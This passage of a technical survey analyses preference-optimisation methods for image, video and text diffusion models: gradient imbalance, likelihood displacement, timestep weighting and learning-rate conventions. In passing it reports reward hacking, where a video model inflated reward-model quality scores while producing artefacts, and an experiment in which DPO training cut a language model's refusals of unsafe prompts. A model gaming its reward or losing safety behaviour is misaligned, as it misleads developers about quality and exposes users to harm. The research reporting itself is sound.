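$$\Delta d^w=-\|g_w\|^2+g_w\cdot g_l,\qquad \Delta d^l=\|g_l\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l$$

The gap $d^w-d^l$ changes by $-\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never positive, so a small enough step lowers the loss. But the preferred error rises whenever $g_w\cdot g_l>\|g_w\|^2$, which happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected one is sufficiently longer. Suppose $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. Then $g_w\cdot g_l=1.6$, so the preferred error rises by 0.6 and the rejected error by 2.4. The gap falls by 1.8, although the model has become worse on both images.

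The imbalance can reinforce itself. The gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error, so raising the error on the rejected sample tends to increase the norm of $g_l$ and strengthen the next push upward.

Fu and colleagues plotted both errors, relative to the reference model, while training Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 2,000 steps. Both errors rose as the gap between them widened as intended, and the images became oversaturated and distorted. *Reg-DPO* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in video generation, where training often collapsed into grid-like blurring.

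A higher error on the dataset's preferred images is not always harmful, because a model may become worse at denoising them as it learns to generate better ones. The deterioration of the generated images is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than the error curve alone.

### Likelihood displacement in language models

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the corresponding effect in language models likelihood displacement. The loss falls during training, but so does the average log-probability of the preferred answers. Other answers must then become more likely. The displacement is benign if those answers are as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

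The catastrophic kind can occur with a single prompt and one-word answers. When Razin and colleagues trained the language model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe prompts, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent.

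They trace the effect to preferred and rejected answers that look alike to the network, and measure this with the score

$$h_w\cdot h_l-\|h_w\|^2$$

Here $h_w$ and $h_l$ are sums of hidden embeddings, the internal vectors from which the network predicts each token of an answer. The condition for a rising denoising error has the same form, with gradients in place of embeddings. Removing high-scoring pairs prevented the drop in refusals and worked better than adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers.

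Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that one training step on a single pair made the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended, but one step on a whole dataset made many preferred answers less likely. They attribute this partly to the fact that an update for one answer also affects others with similar meanings.

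The DPO loss does not rule this out. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the same loss also follows from an objective that penalises changes only to answers in the dataset. For an answer with density ratio $r$, that penalty is proportional to $r\log r$, which is lowest at $r=1/e$. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those inside it, the optimum gives every answer in the dataset at most 37 per cent of its reference probability. Their alternative for language models, SquaredPO, uses a penalty that is lowest at $r=1$.

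The likelihood of preferred answers can fall during training and still end up higher than it was before training. *ACPO* (2026) tracked DPO on a vision–language model. The implicit reward of the rejected answers fell to −25, while that of the preferred answers rose and then declined to about +2, so the preferred answers were still more likely than under the reference model. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), by contrast, shows the log-probabilities of both answers falling in Pythia-410M, a small language model, once DPO begins.

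When a language model gives one answer less probability, other answers must gain probability, and they may be just as good. The comparison with diffusion models is limited because denoising errors have no such constraint. A network can become worse at denoising every image at once.

### Limiting the rejected sample's gradient

Diffusion-SDPO, the method of Fu and colleagues, multiplies the rejected image's gradient by a factor $\lambda$. The update then follows $-(g_w-\lambda g_l)$, and to first order the preferred error changes by

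$$\Delta d^w=-\|g_w\|^2+\lambda\,g_w\cdot g_l$$

If $g_w\cdot g_l$ is zero or negative, the preferred error cannot rise for any positive $\lambda$. Otherwise, it does not rise as long as

$$\lambda\le\frac{\|g_w\|^2}{g_w\cdot g_l}$$

In the numerical example, this limit is $1/1.6=0.625$. The table shows what happens to the same pair with other values of $\lambda$.

| Factor $\lambda$ | Preferred error | Rejected error | Gap $d^w-d^l$ |
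|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Diffusion-DPO) | +0.60 | +2.40 | −1.80 |
| 0.625 (the limit) | 0 | +0.90 | −0.90 |
| 0.0625 (a tenth of the limit) | −0.90 | −1.35 | +0.45 |
| 0 (supervised fine-tuning) | −1.00 | −1.60 | +0.60 |

A very small factor protects the preferred image but can move the gap in the wrong direction, because learning to denoise one image also improves denoising of a similar one.

Computing the limit exactly requires the gradients of both errors with respect to every parameter. In a test by Fu and colleagues, this lengthened a training step by 72 per cent. They therefore use gradients with respect to the network's output, which are simply the error vectors $e_w=\epsilon_\theta(x^w_t)-\epsilon$ and $e_l=\epsilon_\theta(x^l_t)-\epsilon$. The exact limit equals $\|e_w\|^2/(e_w\cdot e_l)$ times a correction $\rho$, which depends on how the two outputs respond to changes in the parameters.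 Diffusion-SDPO replaces this unknown correction with a constant:

$$\lambda_{\text{safe}}=(1-\mu)\,\frac{\|e_w\|^2}{e_w\cdot e_l}$$

The slack parameter $\mu$ lies between 0 and 1, and a larger value weakens the push on the rejected image. The method clips $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ to at most 1 and sets it to 1 when $e_w\cdot e_l$ is not positive. This factor scales only the gradient, so the sigmoid weight still depends on the full rejected error. This version adds almost no training time, but the first-order guarantee holds only where $1-\mu$ is at most the true $\rho$.

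The shortcut probably also depends on the algorithm adding the same noise to both images. Each error vector consists largely of noise that the network could not predict. If each image had its own independent noise, the two vectors would be nearly perpendicular, because they have thousands of dimensions. The formula would then usually give a value above 1, which clipping would reduce to 1, so the safeguard would have no effect.

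### Results with the safeguard

With the safeguard, the preferred error on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell early and stayed low. The rejected error also fell, but more slowly, so the gap between the two still widened as intended. During longer training, the automatic scores of plain Diffusion-DPO rose and then levelled off or declined, while those of Diffusion-SDPO kept rising and then settled at a higher level.

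On the HPS v2 prompts, Diffusion-SDPO's images beat plain Diffusion-DPO's 67.9 per cent of the time, averaged over five automatic measures. The win rate ranged from 78.6 per cent on the HPS v2 score to 52.5 per cent on CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. On SDXL the average was 55.1 per cent, and Diffusion-SDPO lost slightly on aesthetic score. Adding its safeguard to DSPO, whose loss already favours the preferred image, gave an average win rate of 52.0 per cent on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

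On the smaller model, much of the benefit may come from moving closer to supervised fine-tuning. Fu and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0.9 there, which caps the rejected gradient at a tenth of its estimated limit. Supervised fine-tuning alone did about as well as Diffusion-SDPO, with a PickScore of 21.68 against 21.74 and an ImageReward of 0.66 against 0.62. Holding $\lambda$ constant throughout training gave about 60 per cent of Diffusion-SDPO's PickScore gain over Diffusion-DPO. The rejected images do contribute something on SDXL, where supervised fine-tuning lowered the PickScore from 22.90 to 22.28 and Diffusion-SDPO raised it to 23.08.

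The safeguard made the largest difference on FLUX.1-dev, a flow-matching image generator with 12 billion parameters. The model's GenEval score, initially 0.66, fell to 0.23 with plain Diffusion-DPO but rose to 0.71 with the safeguard. A much lower learning rate also prevented the drop but left the model almost unchanged.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee applies to very small steps. If the error surface curves sharply, a larger step can raise the preferred error even when the first-order change is negative. The guarantee also covers each pair separately, but one update averages over 2,048 pairs, so the update for one pair can still harm another's preferred image. Fu and colleagues also compared values of $\mu$ on the same HPS v2 prompts they used to measure these win rates, so the win rates may be somewhat higher than they would be on new prompts.

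Du and colleagues instead add a supervised loss on the preferred video. With $w$ for the pair's current weight in the DPO gradient, their update follows

$$-\big[(w+r)\,g_w-w\,g_l\big]$$

where $r$ sets the strength of the added loss. Increasing $r$ improved performance until it was about equal to $w$, and their default is $r=w$. The preferred video then has twice the weight of the rejected one, which gives the same direction as $\lambda=0.5$ in Diffusion-SDPO. They introduced the extra term to keep guiding the model after $w$ has faded, but with this default it fades as well.

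### Linear-DPO and early saturation

Li, Xu and colleagues think the main problem is the weight $\kappa\,\sigma(\kappa M)$. A language model can reasonably stop learning from a pair once it clearly ranks the two answers correctly. But they argue that an image generator needs many small updates to refine details, and that the sigmoid ends these updates too soon. The model then appears to have converged while its images could still improve.

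The scale $\kappa$ controls both how strongly a pair contributes at first and how early it stops contributing. With $\kappa=2{,}500$, the weight starts at 1,250 and falls to about 0.1 when $M$ reaches −0.004. With $\kappa=500$, it starts at 250 and is still about 60 at that point. Lowering $\kappa$ to delay saturation therefore also makes the first updates smaller. This matters less with the AdamW optimiser, which Li, Xu and colleagues use, because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients and so largely cancels a constant factor. AdamW does not cancel the effect of saturation, which changes which pairs the model learns from.

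Linear-DPO removes $\kappa$ from in front of the sigmoid and replaces the sigmoid with a straight line. With $x=\kappa M$, the new weight is

$$\mathrm{clip}(0.2x+0.5,\;0.01,\;1)$$

where clipping replaces values below 0.01 or above 1 with those limits. The method treats this weight as a constant when it computes the gradient and multiplies it by $g_w-g_l$.

| $x=\kappa M$ | Sigmoid weight | Linear weight |
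|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (wrong order) | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 0 (start) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| −2.5 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.01 |
| −10 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |

The straight line itself delays saturation only slightly, and it gives a lower weight than the sigmoid when $\kappa M$ is between about $-4.6$ and $-1.8$. The longer training signal comes mainly from the minimum weight of 0.01 and from a smaller scale, since Li, Xu and colleagues chose $\kappa=250$ for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 500 for SDXL. At $M=-0.002$, the sigmoid with $\kappa=2{,}500$ gives a weight below 0.01, while the linear rule with $\kappa=250$ gives 0.4. Linear-DPO's moving-average reference also keeps pairs contributing to training for longer.

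To compare shapes for the weight, they trained on part of the Pick-a-Pic dataset with four curves, all rescaled to the same range: the line, the sigmoid, and the "loss-averse" and "risk-seeking" utilities from Diffusion-KTO. The line reached the highest PickScore, followed by the sigmoid. They describe the sigmoid's lead over the other two as consistent with Diffusion-KTO's results, but in Diffusion-KTO the slope of the utility determines an image's weight, whereas here the weight is the height of the curve. The floor also helped. The best value tried was 0.01, and larger floors reduced the score. All these comparisons use one automatic measure, and the test of curves compares the best score each curve reached.

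### Whether the two diagnoses conflict

Diffusion-SDPO and Linear-DPO change different factors of the same update:

$$-\,w(M)\,\big(g_w-\lambda\,g_l\big)$$

Linear-DPO changes $w$, which determines how long a pair contributes, and keeps $\lambda$ at 1. Diffusion-SDPO keeps the sigmoid in $w$ and changes $\lambda$, which determines the balance between the two images. A developer could combine the two changes.

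In practice, though, the balance affects whether longer training helps. With $\lambda=1$, the floor in Linear-DPO keeps pushing up the rejected error throughout training, which can also raise the error on the preferred image. The longer runs by Fu and colleagues are consistent with this concern: extra training helped when the safeguard was used, but eventually stopped helping without it. Linear-DPO nevertheless achieved good scores without a safeguard. Its training curves show how often the model ranked pairs correctly but not the two errors separately, so they don't show whether the preferred error rose.

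Du and colleagues connect the two diagnoses by observing that a large beta makes the weight decay sharply and arguing that this rapid convergence increases both errors. The decay alone cannot explain the increase, because it shrinks both gradients by the same factor. The large initial weight is a more likely cause, because it can move the model a long way before the weight decays. A smaller $\kappa$ might then reduce both the early damage and the early fading of the training signal. It seems safer to balance the gradients first, then make the training signal last longer once the preferred error is stable.

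Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, offer another explanation. Natural images occupy a thin, curved region of the space of all possible images. Moving along this region changes what a picture shows, but moving off it spoils the picture. Diffusion-DPO measures errors equally in every direction, so it restrains useful changes as much as harmful ones.

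They illustrate this with a small diffusion model trained on points on a circle in 32-dimensional space. Each preference pair favoured a point on the right half over one on the left. Diffusion-DPO moved the generated points to the right, but many left the circle. No pair contained a point off the circle, so nothing in the preference data penalised such points. Their remedy penalises errors more heavily in directions where the reference network's prediction is most sensitive to small changes in its input. They report average win rates above 60 per cent against existing methods. Limiting $\lambda$ would not necessarily have the same effect, because it changes the size of the rejected image's push but not its direction.

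### An entropy term against overfitting

Shekhar, Singh and Zhang (2024), in *SEE-DPO*, address another way images can deteriorate. They trained models with D3PO and with SPO, which uses a reward model to compare images at every denoising step. Both methods learn from images the model itself generates. With D3PO, the reward kept rising as the images became repetitive and noisy, while with SPO it stalled at a low level. Shekhar and colleagues argue that the pretrained model's outputs already lack variety, so penalising departures from that model cannot prevent collapse.

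Their remedy adds an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more outputs. With $\gamma$ for the strength of the bonus and $H$ for entropy, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})+\beta\gamma\,H(p_\theta)$$

Both $\log p_\theta$ terms combine, and the optimum becomes

$$p^*\;\propto\;p_{\text{ref}}^{1/(1+\gamma)}\,e^{r/(\beta(1+\gamma))}$$

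The power $1/(1+\gamma)$ flattens the reference distribution. With $\gamma=3$, a reference that generates one output 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent of the time acts like one that generates them 63 and 37 per cent of the time. Dividing the reward by a larger number also weakens the pull towards high-scoring outputs.

For Diffusion-DPO, the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\Big(-\kappa\big[(1+\gamma)(d^w_\theta-d^l_\theta)-(d^w_{\text{ref}}-d^l_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big)$$

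This has a drawback that Shekhar and colleagues do not discuss. The reference's errors no longer fully cancel the trained model's, so how difficult the images are affects which pairs the model learns from, much as it would without a reference. If the starting errors are 0.2 on the preferred image and 0.3 on the rejected one, $\gamma=3$ and $\kappa=2{,}500$ give a logit of 750 instead of 0.

The method still improved Diffusion-DPO's results on Stable Diffusion 1.5. PickScore rose from 20.79 to 21.01, ImageReward from 0.14 to 0.33, and the average pixel difference between images for the same prompt from 0.374 to 0.430. Shekhar and colleagues tuned both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for their version but ran Diffusion-DPO with its default settings, so the entropy term may not account for the whole gain. Pixel differences can also increase when images become noisier, although ten human raters judged the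 new models' images more diverse.

The case for the entropy term is strongest for methods that train on their own output. Shekhar and colleagues did not see the same early overfitting with Diffusion-DPO, and suggest that its fixed dataset of more than 800,000 images prevented this. The term also does not specifically stop the error on the preferred image from rising, so it does not replace a limit on the rejected image's gradient.

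## Noise schedules and the weighting of noise levels

Each training step uses a preference pair at a single noise level. High noise levels determine an image's composition and low ones determine its detail, so the choice of levels affects whether preference training mainly changes what an image shows or how polished it looks.

### Schedule, sampling and weight

Three settings control this, and they are easy to confuse. The noise schedule fixes how much noise a sample contains at step $t$. The sampling distribution, $\pi$, fixes how often training visits that step. The weight, $\lambda(t)$, multiplies the preference signal there. With $M_t$ for the difference between the two changes in denoising error, the Diffusion-DPO loss is

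$$-\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\pi}\,\log\sigma\big(-\kappa\,\lambda(t)\,M_t\big)$$

The schedule enters through the noisy images from which $M_t$ is computed. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO draws $t$ uniformly and sets $\lambda(t)=1$.

In ordinary diffusion training, visiting a step twice as often has the same average effect as doubling its weight. Here the two changes have different effects because $\lambda(t)$ is inside the sigmoid. Both double a pair's contribution to the gradient at the start of training, when $M_t=0$. But when $\kappa=2{,}500$ and $M_t=-0.001$, visiting the step twice as often still doubles the contribution, while doubling the weight reduces it to less than a fifth of its previous value because the sigmoid saturates sooner.

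### Why fine-tuning keeps the pretrained schedule

During training, an image diffusion network learns which noise level belongs to each step number. At step 500 of 1,000, the linear schedule of Ho and colleagues multiplies the image by 0.28 and the noise by 0.96. The cosine schedule from *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* multiplies them by 0.70 and 0.71. A network trained on the linear schedule would therefore estimate the noise incorrectly in a cosine-schedule image labelled "step 500".

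Changing the schedule would harm both the trained model and the reference model. At first their errors would still be equal, so every implicit reward would still be zero. Only the trained model could then adapt to the new noise levels, because the reference is frozen. Part of the growing difference between their errors would come from this adaptation instead of preference, and that part would cancel within a pair only if both images benefited equally. A sampler that still used the old schedule would also give the adapted model inputs that no longer matched its training.

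A developer who wants to train on different noise levels can give the network the step number that matches the actual noise level. This changes only the distribution from which noise levels are sampled during training.

Apple's TCSM also keeps its pretrained masking schedule for preference training. Changing the schedule might do less damage in a masked text model, because the number of masks already shows how much text is missing. But the factor $1/t$ in the ELBO is correct only if masking levels are distributed uniformly, so a new schedule would need a new factor.

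### The weight from the signal-to-noise ratio

The derivation of Diffusion-DPO produces a weight for each step. It takes a simple form in terms of the signal-to-noise ratio, $\mathrm{SNR}(t)=\bar\alpha_t/(1-\bar\alpha_t)$. If the model's denoising steps have the same variance as the forward process conditioned on the clean image, the weight is

$$\lambda_t=\frac12\left(\frac{\mathrm{SNR}(t-1)}{\mathrm{SNR}(t)}-1\right)$$

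A step gets more weight when it destroys a larger share of the remaining signal. On the linear schedule of Ho and colleagues, the weight is 0.086 at step 10, 0.010 at step 100, 0.006 at step 500 and 0.010 at step 1,000. The weight is large only when the image is almost clean and the network has little to correct except faint texture.

Kang and colleagues and Li, Xu and colleagues both note that implementations usually replace the weight $\lambda(t)$ with a constant, as Ho and colleagues did in pretraining. In preference training, $\lambda(t)$ multiplies $\beta$, so making $\lambda(t)$ constant also changes how strongly the loss ties the model to the reference at each noise level.

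### Unequal rewards across time steps

Kang and colleagues measured the implicit reward at different noise levels on 5,000 validation pairs from Pick-a-Pic, using a model trained with their reference updates. In the early steps of generation, where noise is highest, the rewards were smaller and less often ranked the two images correctly. The researchers conclude that the model learns too little about preferences at the steps that determine composition.

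Part of the difference in size is a matter of units. A noise prediction implies an estimate $\hat x_0$ of the clean image, and the two errors are related by

$$\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\|^2=\mathrm{SNR}(t)\,\|x_0-\hat x_0\|^2$$

On Stable Diffusion's schedule, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 0.4 at step 500 and 0.005 at step 1,000. The same mistake in the implied image therefore produces a noise error about 80 times smaller at step 1,000 than at step 500. The lower accuracy at high noise levels may also be partly unavoidable, because the noise hides the differences that the person's choice was based on.

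Kang and colleagues change both the sampling and the weight. They draw step $t$ with probability proportional to $\gamma^t$, counting from the start of generation, so high-noise steps are drawn more often when $\gamma$ is below 1. How much more often depends on whether $t$ counts individual steps or larger intervals. With $\gamma=0.9$ and ten equal intervals, the noisiest interval receives 15 per cent of the draws and the least noisy 6 per cent. If $t$ counted 1,000 separate steps, the ten noisiest would receive 65 per cent.

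Their weight decreases as generation proceeds:

$$\lambda(t)=1+\mathrm{norm}\big(1/\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}(t)}\big)$$

The normalised term runs from 0 to 1, so the weight is 2 at the highest noise level and 1 at the lowest. On Stable Diffusion's schedule the weight is still only about 1.1 at step 500, so most of the increase falls on the noisiest steps. The weighting compensates for only a small part of the difference in reward size. In an earlier version of the paper, Kang and colleagues say they keep the weight from falling further at low noise because a very small value would loosen the tie to the reference there and could ruin the model.

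The table shows the effect of each change on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with Pick-a-Pic prompts.

| Reference model | Time steps | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Uniform, constant weight | 21.36 | 27.19 | 0.32 |
| Frozen | Full time-step strategy | 21.10 | 26.57 | 0.16 |
| Updated | Uniform, constant weight | 21.88 | 27.63 | 0.58 |
| Updated | Oversampling, $\gamma=0.8$ | 21.66 | 27.49 | 0.52 |
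| Updated | Oversampling, $\gamma=0.8$, and new weight | 21.90 | 27.65 | 0.61 |
| Updated | Oversampling, $\gamma=0.9$ | 21.82 | 27.71 | 0.64 |
| Updated | Oversampling, $\gamma=0.9$, and new weight | 21.93 | 27.84 | 0.65 |

The time-step strategy made all three scores worse with a frozen reference but helped slightly with an updated one. The PickScore gain of 0.05 is hardly larger than the standard error of 0.03 that the earlier version gives for such averages. The ImageReward gain of 0.07 is more convincing because the corresponding standard error is 0.02.

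The weight seems to matter more than the oversampling. In the earlier version's ablation, oversampling raised the average win rate against the original model from 76.8 to 77.0 per cent, and adding the new weight raised it to 78.8. Oversampling also made the model diverge sharply from the pretrained one at high noise levels. The weight reduced this divergence even though the scores improved, as one would expect if pairs with a larger weight saturate sooner.

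### Preferences at intermediate steps

Diffusion-DPO gives every noisy version of an image the same label as the finished image. This assumes a single hidden reward for the whole denoising path. *A Dense Reward View on Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion with Preference* (2024) objects to that assumption and calls such a reward sparse. The loss treats all steps alike, although the first few may matter most.

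The remedy is a discount factor, a standard device in reinforcement learning. If $\Delta_k$ is the difference in log ratios at the $k$-th step of generation, the uniform sum over steps becomes

$$\sum_k\gamma^k\Delta_k=C\,\mathbb{E}_{k}\big[\Delta_k\big],\qquad C=\sum_k\gamma^k$$

where the average draws $k$ with probability $\gamma^k/C$. Discounting the reward is therefore the same as sampling early steps more often, and Kang and colleagues took their sampler from this work. They draw one step per pair, which puts the average outside the sigmoid. Discounting changes how much each step counts, but a noisy version of the preferred image still receives the label "preferred" at every step.

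SPO, which compares images at every denoising step, instead uses a reward model that can evaluate noisy images. The image it prefers at one step need not lead to the preferred final image. But the reward model needs training data, and people can't usefully compare two images that are mostly noise. According to *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), SPO assumes that the order of two images stays the same when both receive the same noise. The reward model is therefore still trained on labels from the final images. This is less rigid than copying those labels into the DPO loss, because the reward model can learn to assign the two images nearly equal probabilities of being preferred where noise hides the difference.

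Liu and colleagues make the same assumption for a video reward model. They add identical noise to both videos in a pair, train the reward model on the original label, and use its gradient to steer a video generator during sampling. When the reward covered only agreement with the prompt, the steered videos beat those from the unsteered generator on prompt agreement 70.4 per cent of the time. When the reward covered only visual and motion quality, they did so 26.7 per cent of the time. The copied labels therefore contain useful information about noisy states, although the experiment does not measure how many are wrong.

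### Deriving the loss for flow matching

Flow-matching models need a different derivation because their sampler adds no noise. Each state determines the next one exactly, so if two models have slightly different velocities, each assigns zero probability to the other's steps. The DPO loss therefore has no finite density ratio to use.

Li, Xu and colleagues solve this by replacing the deterministic path with a random one that has the same distribution of samples at every time. The formulas here follow their convention, in which $t=0$ is data and $t=1$ is noise. The noisy sample is $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$ and the target velocity is $v=\epsilon-x_0$. Running backwards from noise to data, the random process is

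$$dx_t=\Big(v_t-\frac{g^2(t)}{2}\nabla\log p_t(x_t)\Big)dt+g(t)\,d\bar w_t$$

Here $g(t)$ sets the amount of fresh noise, and the gradient term corrects for it so that the distribution at each time stays the same. For this straight path, the gradient follows from the velocity:

$$\nabla\log p_t(x_t)=-\frac{x_t+(1-t)v_t}{t}$$

A short backward step of size $h$ then has a Gaussian distribution with variance $g^2h$ and mean

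$$x_t-h\Big[v_t+\frac{g^2}{2t}\big(x_t+(1-t)v_t\big)\Big]$$

The trained and reference models have the same variance and differ only in $v_t$. The rest follows the derivation for noise prediction, with squared velocity errors in place of noise errors. The factor in front of them is

$$\beta T\cdot\frac{h}{2g^2}\left(1+\frac{g^2(1-t)}{2t}\right)^2$$

Li, Xu and colleagues set $h=1$, but time runs from 0 to 1, so a step of that size would cover the whole path. With $T$ equal steps, $h=1/T$ and the factor $T$ cancels. Their formula is therefore $T$ times too large for the same $\beta$, which makes no practical difference if the developer tunes the total scale.

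The choice of $g$ matters more, because every positive $g$ gives the same distribution of samples but a different weight on the loss. As $g$ approaches zero, the weight becomes infinite, which is the original problem with deterministic paths. The weight is smallest, at $(1-t)/t$, when $g^2=2t/(1-t)$. That choice reproduces the forward noising process of an ordinary diffusion model, and the weight then agrees with the signal-to-noise formula in the limit of many small steps. The derivation therefore does not determine a single correct weight, and Li, Xu and colleagues use a constant weight in practice.

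### A decreasing weight against a constant

Liu and colleagues reach a different weight by a shorter route. They start from the Diffusion-DPO loss with its constant weight and convert noise errors into velocity errors. Since $\epsilon=x_t+(1-t)v$,

$$\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\|^2=(1-t)^2\,\|v-v_\theta\|^2$$

and the constant $\beta$ becomes $\beta_t=\beta(1-t)^2$. The table compares the weights on the velocity error for $\beta=1$, with the step size $h=1/T$.

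| Noise level $t$ | Random process, $g=1$ | Random process, $g^2=2t/(1-t)$ | $(1-t)^2$ | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.1 | 9.0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1 |

Liu and colleagues tested $\beta(1-t)^2$ against a constant on their own text-to-video model. They used a reward model trained on 182,000 human comparisons both to relabel the training pairs and to judge the results. The relabelling used the average of its scores for visual quality, motion quality and agreement with the prompt. The win rates below are against the original model, on prompts from VideoGen-Eval. VBench is a separate automatic benchmark.

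| Measure | Original model | $\beta(1-t)^2$ | Constant $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality, win rate | 50% | 88.4% | 91.0% |
| Motion quality, win rate | 50% | 91.2% | 81.0% |
| Agreement with prompt, win rate | 50% | 28.1% | 68.3% |
| VBench total score | 83.19 | 80.90 | 83.41 |

The decreasing weight produced smoother motion according to the reward model, but the videos followed their prompts much less well. Liu and colleagues also saw visual artefacts and regard the high quality scores as reward hacking. The lower VBench score supports this interpretation. When they trained only for agreement with the prompt, the constant weight still did better, with 65.5 against 56.0 per cent on the same prompts.

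With equal $\beta$, the decreasing weight is only a third as large on average, so the constant weight might have done better only because it was larger. Liu and colleagues found that the constant weight gave better agreement with the prompt at every $\beta$ they tried, which largely rules out this explanation for that measure. Their human evaluation compares their method, Flow-DPO, with the original model rather than comparing the two weights, so the evidence about the weights comes from automatic scores on one video generator.

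Their explanation is less well supported than their result. They argue that a small $\beta_t$ at high noise leaves the model too free to depart from the reference, so it overfits there. But $\beta_t$ also scales the gradient. At $t=0.9$ the initial scaling is only 1 per cent of its value at $t=0$, so the model at first learns least at high noise. The extra freedom can matter only later, once pairs at low noise have saturated. A simpler explanation is that the model learned too little at the noise levels that determine what a video shows, which would fit the poor agreement with prompts.

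Liu and colleagues suspect that the decreasing weight also explains why DPO had earlier made a flow-matching image model worse. *ColorFLUX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which applies the loss to colouring old photographs, cites the video experiment as evidence for a constant weight.

A constant weight has different effects in the two kinds of model, however. A constant weight on velocity errors equals a weight of $1/(1-t)^2$ on noise errors, which is 4 at $t=0.5$ and 100 at $t=0.9$. Switching from a noise-predicting model to a velocity-predicting one while keeping the weight constant therefore shifts the emphasis strongly towards high noise. Kang and colleagues' weight shifts it in the same direction, but by a factor of two at most.

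## Learning rate, warmup and batch size

Published learning rates for preference training of diffusion models range from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$, partly because the losses differ and partly because papers report the rate differently. A developer who copies a rate from one recipe to another can therefore be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

### Five recipes

The table covers two text recipes, TCSM (the BCE method of Zhang and colleagues) and LLaDA 1.5. It also covers three image recipes, which are the Diffusion-SDPO runs of Fu and colleagues, the Linear-DPO runs of Li and colleagues, and an example from the *Diffusion-DPO* guide of the open-source training library VeRL-Omni, updated in June 2026. The VeRL-Omni example trains the image generator Qwen-Image to write legible text in pictures. A dash means the published recipe gives no value.

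| | TCSM | LLaDA 1.5 | Diffusion-SDPO | Linear-DPO | VeRL-Omni example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Adam | AdamW | – | AdamW | – |
| Learning rate | $10^{-5}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$, cosine decay | $10^{-8}$ (SD 1.5), $10^{-9}$ (SDXL) | $5\times10^{-6}$ | – |
| Weight decay | $10^{-5}$ | 0.01 | – | – | – |
| Momentum parameters | 0.9, 0.95 | 0.9, 0.95 | – | – | – |
| Warmup | First 10% of steps | 15 steps | – | 200 steps | – |
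| Batch size | 256 | 64 | 2,048 | 128 | – |
| Length | 10 passes | 1 pass | 2,000 steps | 2 passes (SD3-Medium) | 300 steps |
| Beta or total scale | $\beta$ = 0.1 to 5 (divisor) | $\beta$ = 0.2 | Official settings of each base method | $\kappa$ = 250 or 500 | $\beta$ = 100 |
| Low-rank adapters | – | – | – | – | Rank 64 |

A low-rank adapter leaves the original weights frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. At rank 64, an adapter for a 3,000 by 3,000 matrix trains 384,000 numbers instead of nine million. Switching the adapters off restores the starting model, so training doesn't need a second copy of the weights as a reference. Learning rates for adapters and full weights are not comparable, because a step of the same size changes the weight matrix by a different amount when it is applied to the thin matrices than when it is applied to the weights directly.

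VeRL-Omni sets $\beta$ to 2,000 by default, 20 times the value in its example. In that example, the model generates 16 images per prompt, and a reward model picks the best and worst as the preference pair.

### The thousandfold gap

TCSM uses a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a thousand times the $10^{-8}$ that Diffusion-SDPO uses on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Li and colleagues attribute the tiny rates of image methods to the size of the gradient. The pairwise gradient is multiplied by the total scale $\kappa$, so with $\kappa=2{,}500$ each pair starts with a weight of 1,250. In TCSM, $\beta$ only shifts the logit, and the starting weights on the two samples add up to 1 for any $\beta$. Multiplying Diffusion-SDPO's rate by 1,250 gives $1.25\times10^{-5}$, which is close to TCSM's rate.

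That would settle the matter if these methods used plain gradient descent. Adam instead keeps a running average $\hat m$ of each weight's gradient and another, $\hat v$, of its square, and takes the step

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. If every gradient becomes 1,250 times larger, so do $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$, and the step stays the same. The size of the gradient therefore can't explain most of the gap.

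Much of the difference between reported learning rates may be notation. Kang and colleagues multiply the base rate of $10^{-8}$ by the batch size of 2,048, which gives an effective rate of about $2\times10^{-5}$, twice that of TCSM. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which fine-tunes the same two Stable Diffusion models with $\beta=5{,}000$, also multiplies $10^{-8}$ by the batch size. But *Diffusion-RPO* (2024) gives the rate as $(2000/\beta)\times2.048\times10^{-8}$, or about $8\times10^{-9}$ at its $\beta$ of 5,000. Fu and colleagues list $10^{-8}$ without saying whether their code multiplies it.

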